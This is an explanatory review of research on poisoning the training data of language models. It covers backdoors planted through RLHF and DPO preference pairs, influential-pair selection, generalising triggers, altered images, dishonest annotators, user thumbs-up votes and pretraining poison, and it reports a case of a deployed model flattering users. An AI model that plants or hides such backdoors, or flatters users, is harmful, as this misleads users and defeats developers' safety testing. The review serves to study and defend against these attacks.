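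In the next stage, the language model wrote its own responses to the same requests, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards responses that the poisoned reward model scored highly. Rando and Tramèr then gave the models 224 test requests, with and without the secret word, and measured the harm in the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. After one pass through the training requests, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs (about 2,100) were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at about the same rate, and both stayed safe when the word was absent.

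This stage is harder for the attacker. Training reuses the attacker's requests, but the language model now writes the answers and the reward model judges them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one in every 100 requests that contain the trigger word. With 210 such requests, one pass of training would produce about two harmful answers to reward, and with 2,100 it would produce about 21. Rando and Tramèr likewise suggest that more poisoned requests help the model learn that harmful answers earn a high reward. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels well because honest annotators disagree so often.

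Two passes of training at a 3% rate also produced a backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass at 5%, even though the model saw more requests with the secret word (about 2,550, compared with 2,100). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees. But the second pass repeated the same examples, so the 5% run also had more distinct poisoned examples, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

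The attacker also needed fewer poisoned pairs for a narrower aim. When they poisoned only requests about murder, 3% of the pairs was enough to create a backdoor that worked on that subject but did not spread far beyond it.

Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but also more general. Rando and Tramèr trained other 7B models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. In those models, the trigger word did not unlock harmful answers to new requests.

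The attack depends on the developer using the same requests in both stages and not checking the labels. If the developer used new requests for reinforcement learning, none of them would contain the secret word, and the language model would probably never learn to respond to it.

### When reinforcement learning amplifies the poison

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that reinforcement learning can also strengthen an attack. Their attacker uses no trigger and wants the model to praise or criticise a particular target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, as often as possible. They added 3,500 pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, equal to 1% of its 349,000. In a second test, they added 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's helpfulness data, equal to 4.6% of its 44,000.

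In each round of training, a language model with 11 billion parameters wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one that the poisoned reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning the intended mentions were becoming more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Making the model criticise a target was harder than making it praise one. In 10 of the 12 attacks that promoted a target, the model praised it in at least 95% of answers, whatever the question.

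Both studies also put poisoned responses into the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model often already made the intended mention in some of its responses, which reinforcement learning could then make more frequent. Every attack succeeded when this rate was above 5.3%. At a rate of 5.3%, a batch of 32 responses has an 82% chance of including at least one with the mention, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%. Mentioning a soft drink is also a smaller change for a model than answering requests it has learned to refuse.

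The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pairs, so accuracy tests on such pairs would not have exposed the attack. Reading the language model's answers would have exposed it, at least in the extreme cases, because the model praised the target in response to unrelated questions. A reward model trained on clean data rarely chose the poisoned responses until they were in the majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the data for the two training stages from different sources.

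Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in *RLHFPoison*. They tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers, which would cost users more where companies charge by the token. They flipped roughly 16,500 preference labels, 5% of the dataset. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's in 73% of cases. In a version with a trigger, the poisoned model's answer was longer for 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

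### Choosing the most influential pairs

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, so the attacker does not have to wait for the model to produce a harmful answer. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same harmlessness dataset as Rando and Tramèr and planted the same kind of backdoor in three models with about seven billion parameters each. They reported success after poisoning only 0.5% of the pairs, choosing those whose flipped labels should have the most influence. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of the harm in Llama 2 7B's answers after five passes of training.

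| Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Harm rating, random pairs | Harm rating, influential pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40 | 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| about 210 | 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| about 425 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| about 1,700 | 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| about 2,100 | 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

At 0.5% the effect was clear but weaker than at 4%. About 210 carefully chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. Random pairs had no visible effect at 0.5% or 1%, so without careful selection DPO needed about as many poisoned pairs as RLHF had. Much of DPO's apparent weakness therefore comes from the choice of pairs. The effect also depended on the length of training, since the 210 influential pairs raised the rating only to 2.09 after two passes instead of five.

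Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on the clean data and then flipped the labels of the pairs on which it was most confident. This selection worked because a flipped label influences training most when it contradicts a confident judgment. An attacker using the same method would need the whole dataset and a good guess at the developer's model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs at the 0.5% level, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An annotator who has to label whatever pairs arrive would have less freedom to choose which labels to flip.

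The trigger also made the attack much easier. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip the labels on as much as 25% of the dataset, or about 10,600 pairs, to make the model harmful in general, even when they chose influential pairs. The unpoisoned pairs, which are the majority, contradict a general preference for harm, but they don't contradict a preference tied to the trigger because none of them contain it.

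None of these experiments shows what one or two poisoned pairs can do in a very small set. One pair in fifteen is a poisoning rate of 6.7%, above the 5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's language models. But their models learned the trigger from about 2,100 examples with different requests, where the trigger word was the obvious common feature. A single poisoned pair would provide little evidence that the flipped label depends on one word rather than on the rest of the request.

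### Differences between models

Larger models are not reliably safer. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The first of its two attacks aimed to make a model mention a target whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The four targets were two companies, a politician and immigration. The researchers poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data, or about 4,800 pairs if they used the full training set. The table shows how much the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target, averaged over the four targets.

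| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Increase in mentions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 0.7 |

The attack's effect varied widely within a single model, which the averages don't show. The trigger raised Llama-2-7B's mentions of Donald Trump by 96 points but its mentions of Tesla by only 4. Results also depended heavily on the trigger. The main trigger raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by only 6 points, but another trigger raised them by 97. A low score in this table therefore does not show that a model would resist a different version of the attack.

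The second attack used a trigger to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers poisoned 5% of another preference dataset and measured the damage with a reward model. Helpfulness and instruction-following fell much further than truthfulness and honesty. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average drop grew steadily with model size, from 16 points for the smallest model to 33 for the largest. One reason may be that better models start with higher scores, which can fall further.

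Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the share of answers with the intended mention rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted formula is

ln(share of answers that mention Tesla) = 143.37 × poisoning rate − 7.41

This formula gives a share of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about four, so the first few poisoned examples add almost nothing. In this case, that suggests a different conclusion from Fu and colleagues' claim that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But the formula is only a rough guide. The version fitted to Qwen-1.5-14B predicts that 6.5% of answers will mention Tesla at a 3% rate, whereas the trigger raised mentions by 65 percentage points in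 the main test.

### Triggers that generalise

A backdoor can respond to triggers that never appeared in the training data. In another POISONBENCH test, every prompt stated the current year. The researchers poisoned the pairs dated 2024 and 2025 and left those dated 2022 and 2023 clean. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although the model had seen neither year in training. The model had apparently learned a rule closer to "2024 or later" than to "2024 or 2025". A defender who found the poisoned pairs and tested only the years in them would underestimate how often the backdoor could activate.

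In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack on DPO-trained models to achieve this kind of generalisation. The backdoor activates only when a request is both violent and angry, however the anger is worded. They generated more than 5,000 angry messages with GPT-4.1 and held some back to test the backdoor on wording absent from the training data. It responded to this new wording more reliably than backdoors built on fixed phrases did, and it remained largely hidden from the defences they tried.

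The theoretical explanation is that a poisoned example affects a new request more strongly when both would push the model's weights in similar directions. A set of examples that covers the main ways of expressing anger can therefore affect how the model responds to many messages that are not in the set.

People other than the attacker might activate a backdoor that has a broad trigger. Only the attacker is likely to type a secret word, but an angry person asking for help with violence could activate the GREAT backdoor by accident, and harmful advice could do the most damage in that case. A broad trigger may also make the backdoor easier for defenders to find, because testers are unlikely to guess a secret word but could easily include angry requests in a safety test.

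### Altered images with correct labels

An attacker can poison preference pairs without using false labels. If the model handles images as well as text, the attacker can also hide the poison in the images. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) showed this in October. In one test, Jian and Yang very slightly changed the pixels in photographs of green traffic lights. The labels correctly marked answers that called the lights green as preferred, but after DPO training, the model described unaltered red lights as green.

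Jian and Yang calculated the pixel changes so that training on the pair, even with its correct answer, would shift the weights to make the wrong answer more likely for red lights. To calculate these changes, the attacker must have the weights of the model that the developer starts from.

The clean dataset contained 12,283 pairs. Adding about 246 poisoned pairs, or 2%, made Qwen3-VL-2B call red lights green in 98% of test images. The same number of poisoned pairs made it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in about 80%. Making it call red cars blue took about 614 and worked in 66.5%. Random changes to the pixels had almost no effect. The 8-billion-parameter version was harder to attack than Qwen3-VL-2B on traffic lights but easier on cars.

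The altered images were about as effective as flipped labels, which succeeded in 98.5% of cases on traffic lights, 84% on Trump and 64% on cars. Like the correctly labelled film reviews that can plant a backdoor in a prompt, these pairs would pass a check of their labels. The attack also needs no trigger, so anyone who showed the model a red light could get the wrong answer. A developer who tested the model on red lights would notice the problem immediately, but general tests of image understanding showed little change.

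The clean pairs were mostly image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects the images contained. Few of them could have taught the model to tell red lights from green ones, so they probably did little to counteract the 246 poisoned pairs, as with the flipped pairs about home addresses in the earlier example.

### Learned preferences and generated answers

A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training data that also raises a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in 82% to 100% of test cases across all 30 combinations of task, model and method.

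They then tried DPO on Anthropic's preference data, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. That would be about 16,000 pairs if they used the full training set. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the model to respond with a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed such a view, and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

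| Model | Preferred the attacker's response, before and after training | Gave the unwanted answer to new prompts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because DPO rewards a model for making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, not for making the chosen response probable in itself. Suppose a model gives a neutral answer 60% of the time, a hostile answer 1% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. Training could lower the neutral answer to 0.5% and raise the hostile one to 2%. The model would then be four times as likely to give the hostile answer as the neutral one, but would still give the hostile answer only once in every 50 attempts.

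Another possible explanation is that the models learned the particular pairs used in training without learning to prefer negative opinions of AI in general. The preference figures come from those pairs, while the answers came from new prompts. Measuring how often the models prefer the attacker's response in new pairs, and what they write in answer to the prompts they trained on, would help separate the explanations. Each model also had only one training run, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly chance.

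DPO does not always leave such a gap. Fu and colleagues used it to raise Qwen-1.5-14B's mentions of their four targets by an average of 82 points, and Jian and Yang reached 98% on traffic lights. The range of possible answers may matter. A model asked about the colour of a traffic light has few plausible replies, so making "red" less likely will usually make "green" more likely. But a model discussing AI has many non-hostile ways to avoid the neutral answer in the training data.

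More training might also narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues trained their models on the data for one pass, whereas the harm in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment kept growing over several passes. If a developer trained the poisoned model further, or used it to generate and select new training data, a preference that rarely affected its answers at first could affect them more often.

When a model judges other models' answers, people can use its verdicts directly. Any ranking or filtering that relied on the verdicts of a grader with a backdoor, such as the one in *BadJudge*, would be wrong from the first case that contained the trigger. If a developer instead used the grader to train another model, the grader would play the same role as Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model. Their results suggest that the second model might not pick up the backdoor unless the trigger appeared in enough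 of its training prompts.

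## One dishonest annotator or user

One dishonest annotator may be able to supply the hundreds of poisoned labels an attack needs. That person's influence depends on how the developer combines different people's labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single liar can ruin the result of a method that averages everyone's preferences. They also prove that a method that never rewards lying can perform badly even when everyone is honest.

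### How one lie can decide an average

In their set-up, each of k annotators compares n pairs of responses that the developer has chosen. An annotator's true reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or length, and the weights differ between annotators. The developer estimates every annotator's weights from their labels and then chooses the policy with the highest average reward. To get a policy that suits them better, an annotator can lie by labelling the pairs as someone with different weights would.

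One annotator can change which response wins with a small lie. Suppose one annotator cares only about frankness and another only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 points of each, while response B has 0.75 points of frankness and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like frankness, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The liar's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the least satisfied annotator as satisfied as possible.

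The damage can be much greater if the dishonest annotator claims to care about something that matters to nobody. Suppose that four honest annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and care about nothing else. A fifth wants answers to mention a certain company and gives that a weight of 1. The model can write either an accurate answer in plain prose or an inaccurate one in bullet points that mentions the company in passing, which scores 0.1 for mentioning the company. Nobody cares about bullet points, but the fifth annotator labels the pairs as if bullet points had a weight of 10, the highest the method allows.

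| | Accurate answer | Bulleted answer |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Average reward after the lie | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The developer now chooses the bulleted answer, and the true average reward falls from 1.6 to 0.02. The four honest annotators have no opinion about bullet points, so their labels don't counteract the dishonest ones. The fainter the mention of the company, the closer the true average reward gets to zero, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues say the chosen policy can be almost arbitrarily bad.

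This attack works only because the honest annotators' preferences are weak compared with the strongest the method allows. If they had also given accuracy a weight of 10, one liar could not have overcome their combined weight of 40. The proof assumes even weaker preferences in larger groups, because each honest annotator's weight shrinks as the number of annotators grows. One liar among a thousand could therefore win this way only if the other 999 had very weak preferences.

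Annotators give labels, though, and never state their weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a weight of 2 has an 88% chance of picking a response that is one point better, while someone with a weight of 10 has a 99.995% chance. An annotator therefore only has to choose the same way every time to exaggerate their weight, and a developer could easily mistake this for careful work.

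### When the developer pools the labels

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels and fits one reward model to them, without estimating each person's weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this limits one annotator's influence. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that the training questions resemble the ones the model will face, and that the model chooses between answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. On average, the pooled model then serves people exactly as well as a system that picks an annotator at random for each question and copies that person's choice. Each annotator's chance of being picked is their share of the labels on that question.

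If the five annotators in the example each supply an equal share of the labels and all are honest, the model gives the accurate answer 80% of the time. If the fifth annotator always votes for the bulleted answer, that falls to 70%, so the lie no longer decides the outcome. An annotator who supplied most of the labels on a narrow subject would still control what the model learned about it.

Pooling labels does not remove an annotator's reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when honest labels are noisy, an annotator always gains by exaggerating. Annotators who already choose their preferred answer every time have nothing to exaggerate and gain nothing by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the incentive in terms of voting, because pooled labels act much like a Borda count. In a Borda count, an option scores points for every rival it beats, so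 voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they honestly would.

### The cost of removing every reason to lie

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a better result by lying, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. That limit is 20% with five annotators and 1% with 100, and more data does not raise it.

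The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to the theorem, when at least three candidates could win an election, the only voting rule that never rewards lying is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their first choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each possible response as a candidate and each annotator as a voter. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always choose one annotator's favorite response or choose between only two responses.

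Obeying one annotator, the dictator, can greatly reduce the total reward. If the dictator values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99, while four others value B at 1 and A at almost nothing, the method chooses A for a total reward of about 1, although B would have given 4.99. Picking the dictator at random does not prevent this kind of loss. If five annotators each have a different favourite but all value the same compromise at 0.99, a random dictator still picks a favourite that pleases only one person.

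Real preferences may be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how a random dictatorship would affect welfare in four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare was lost, and the loss was smaller where people agreed more. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

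### A median instead of a mean

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates (the best-fitting weights) that it starts from. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Work out a range of weights around each fit that probably contains the weights the annotator was using. The range narrows as the annotator labels more pairs.
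3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the least favourable medians in that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, stops the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data on it.

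The table compares the mean and the median of five annotators' weights when the fifth annotator lies. A positive result means the model should show more of the quality, and a negative result means it should show less.

| Quality | Weights of the other four | Fifth annotator, true and reported | Mean, before and after the lie | Median, before and after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankness | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | −1 → −10 | 1.2 → −0.6 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
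| Humour | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0.2 → −10 | 0.04 → −2 | 0.2 → −1 |

The lie reverses the sign of the mean weight on frankness but doesn't change the median. The fifth annotator's true weight was already below the median, so reporting a lower one has no effect on it. They could move the median only by reporting a weight higher than their true one, which would push the model further in the direction they dislike. Three of the five annotators would have to report negative weights to make this median negative.

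On humour, the other four annotators are evenly split, so the fifth decides the result under either rule. But this lie goes against the fifth annotator's own slight liking for humour, so they have no reason to tell it if they want a model that suits them.

Because the median limits the effect of exaggerated weights, it also limits the effect of strong feelings that are genuine. Suppose four annotators slightly like graphic detail, with a weight of 0.1 each, and a fifth finds it very distressing, with an honest weight of −5. The mean is −0.92, so the model would avoid graphic detail. The median is 0.1, so the model would include it.

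### The guarantee and its assumptions

With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability:

most an annotator can gain by lying ∝ κ × √(d/n)

most that average reward can fall short of the best ∝ √(d/k) + k × κ* × √(d/n)

Here κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do, and κ* measures only how poorly they cover what the best policy would do. Four times as many comparisons per annotator would halve the first bound. Doubling the number of annotators shrinks the first term of the second bound, but each annotator must then label four times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing, so the developer would need eight times as many labels in total.

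These bounds are little reassurance to a developer with a very small set. If one user supplies all 15 comparisons, there are no other users to include in a median. With three comparisons from each of five people, the ranges around the fitted weights would be extremely wide.

The guarantee also requires that the rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the honest annotators' weights come from a common distribution, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The last assumption is hard to meet because qualities such as length and detail tend to go together. Without it, an annotator may gain by lying about one quality to get another, as the fifth annotator did by using bullet points to get the company mentioned. The median would still have chosen the accurate answer in that example, because the median weight on bullet points was zero, but the theorem does not guarantee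 this in general.

Finally, the developer must know which labels came from which person. Someone with three of the five accounts could set every median.

### Self-interest and sabotage

Strategyproofness deters people from lying to get a model they would like better, because lying cannot help them. It does not deter a saboteur, such as an annotator working for a competitor, who wants the model to be bad and doesn't mind if it serves them badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this distinction and contrast their work with research in which an adversary corrupts some fraction of the data.

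Paying for honesty has the same limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the right answer, for example by comparing each annotator's answers with others'. Such payments might make a careless annotator more careful, but they would not stop someone who stood to gain more from a corrupted model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real settings.

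A developer worried about sabotage needs a limit on how far one person's labels can move the model, whatever that person's motives. Training methods that partition the data can provide such a limit. The median provides a weaker one, because it only ensures that a saboteur has no more influence than an honest annotator with the same views. That influence is small when the other annotators mostly agree, but it can decide the outcome when they are evenly divided, as they are on humour.

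### An ordinary user's votes

An attacker may not need to work as an annotator. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies one who can only send prompts to a chatbot and click thumbs up or thumbs down on its replies. This attacker cannot write the replies used for training, as attackers can in most other studies of poisoned preferences. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. If the developer trains on these votes, the model may repeat the falsehood to other users.

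This works well only if the model produces the false statement some of the time. If it never did, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, the vote would change the model little. In a separate check, GPT-5, a much stronger model, also gave the false statement some of the time (43%) when asked to choose at random, but Hillel and colleagues did not train it on the resulting votes.

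In the main experiments they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated responses. About 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset. They used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from responses rated individually as good or bad instead of compared in pairs. They then asked the model about the subject without the instruction to choose at random. Some questions offered a true and a false option, and others were open-ended.

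| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen | False or insecure content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented African animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | None |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | None |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from poisoned prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. A short test of general knowledge showed no significant loss of ability.

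The code result is the most worrying because the model wrote insecure code in most of its open-ended answers. The two attacks on facts did not change open-ended answers, even with up to 5,000 rated responses and 40% of them poisoned. In a larger run with 5,000 poisoned responses out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers contained the poisoned content. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it when they trained models to be negative about AI. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict facts it has learned.

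An attacker who can write the training examples is much stronger than one who can only vote. When the researchers put direct questions and false answers into the training data, using the same number of poisoned items, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

The training method mattered too. With DPO, the attack on the invented animal had an effect of only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 51% to 65%. Still, the result shows that the attack isn't limited to one training method.

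One person's votes would normally make up far less than 10% of a popular product's feedback. But in the test with false financial news, 100 poisoned responses among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the untouched model. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary responses did little to counteract the poisoned ones because they were about other things, which fits the earlier example of the two pairs about home addresses.

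### How realistic the attack is

OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, according to its statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 included a new reward signal based on these votes. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company believes the votes probably contributed to this behavior, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

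That episode shows that votes can change a widely used model in ways its developer did not intend, and that pre-launch checks can miss the change. But the users didn't need to lie or coordinate, because many liked being agreed with. Neither a strategyproof method nor a median would have corrected a preference that most users sincerely held.

OpenAI's process also differed from the experiment in that votes were one of several reward signals, and the model learned from scores on new responses it wrote during training. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the rated responses, so their attack skipped the extra stage that made Rando and Tramèr's attack require about ten times as much poisoned data. They also simulated the feedback, pairing prompts with prepared answers and assigning the votes themselves.

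One person could carry out the attack. If half the attempts produced the false statement, 200 upvotes would take about 400 attempts. These would look suspicious in a log, though, because one account would be repeatedly asking for a random choice between the same kinds of statement. Limiting how many votes from one account enter the training data would force the attacker to create more accounts or recruit other people.

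A median would be harder to apply across users than across paid annotators, because most users rate only a few answers and nobody but the attacker would rate answers about an imaginary animal. If the developer counted every other user as having no preference on the subject, the median would be zero and the attack would fail. But the developer would then also ignore the rating of a pharmacist who was the only user to mark down a dangerous answer about a rare drug.

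## A fixed number of poisoned examples as the training set grows

Planting a simple backdoor takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples even if the rest of the training set is a hundred times larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed this in pretraining, where models learn from raw text, and in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers specify a model's values.

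### 250 documents at every model size

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers trained three models for every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

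Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. Output was visibly degraded when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced an increase above 200, while the attack failed with 100.

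Gibberish does limited harm, but researchers can test for it as soon as pretraining ends. They can't do the same with a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a newly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them.

In a study Anthropic ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, models of all four sizes trained with 500 poisoned documents began to respond to the backdoor trigger about a quarter of the way through training, after seeing roughly 125 of those documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model responded last and most weakly, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

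The 600-million-parameter model also began to respond after about the same number of poisoned documents when its training set was half or double the usual size. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to larger models learning more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean data.

### Why the percentage misleads

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same percentage for both models, it would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

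The figure of 0.00016% can also make the attack seem more powerful than it is. Hardly any of the clean text would have contained the trigger phrase, so the poisoned documents supplied nearly all the evidence about what should follow it. Similarly, the two preference pairs in the earlier example supplied all the evidence about home addresses, because the other 998 pairs were about other things.

The figure also doesn't mean that a tiny share of a small set is enough, because 250 poisoned examples would make up a quarter of a set of 1,000 demonstrations and couldn't fit in a set of 15 preference pairs. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

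### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger phrase and refuse them otherwise. Most of the training data were harmless requests with ordinary answers. The rest were harmful requests, half paired with refusals and half containing the trigger and paired with harmful answers. They trained the model on one pass through the shuffled data and repeated each combination five times.

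The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers used an automated search to find a simple formula that fitted the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the poison count. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
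|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |

The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^k × ln n does, so the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows as log log n. Squaring the size of the dataset doubles ln n, and 4.6 more poisoned examples cancel this out because 0.86^4.6 is about one half. An attacker who needs 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 would therefore need about 35 among a million.

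The dataset's size matters most when there are few poisoned examples. As the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate falls by almost two-thirds with 10 poisoned examples, but by only four percentage points with 30.

Souly and colleagues warn that many equations fit the data as well as this formula, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. They also required the search for a formula to include the dataset's size, so its appearance in the result is not a finding. The success rate it predicts never exceeds 86%, but one model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 answered 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

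It also fails for very small sets. With no poison, it gives a success rate of 0.86/n, or almost 6% for a set of 15. These experiments used datasets of at least 1,000 examples, so they provide no direct evidence about sets of three, seven or fifteen.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The size of the dataset again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

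In another test, the goal was to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer English questions in German after the trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The formula fitted to these results, (2/n)^(0.9^k), where n is the total number of examples and k is the number poisoned, would put that point at only 32 to 37. Rounding may explain the difference, since 0.94 rounds to 0.9 and would give 54 to 63. These formulas are therefore a better guide to how little the dataset's size matters than to how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

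A safety test without the trigger would have missed the backdoor. The Llama model with 100 poisoned examples refused every harmful request that contained neither the trigger nor a similar phrase, and 93% of those that contained a similar phrase. It scored lower than the original model on general tests of ability, but a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored even lower.

The extra clean data in the Llama experiments consisted of harmless requests, so the results show that a developer can't protect a model's handling of harmful requests by adding large amounts of data about other things. The experiments didn't test what thousands of extra refusals would do, because the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples.

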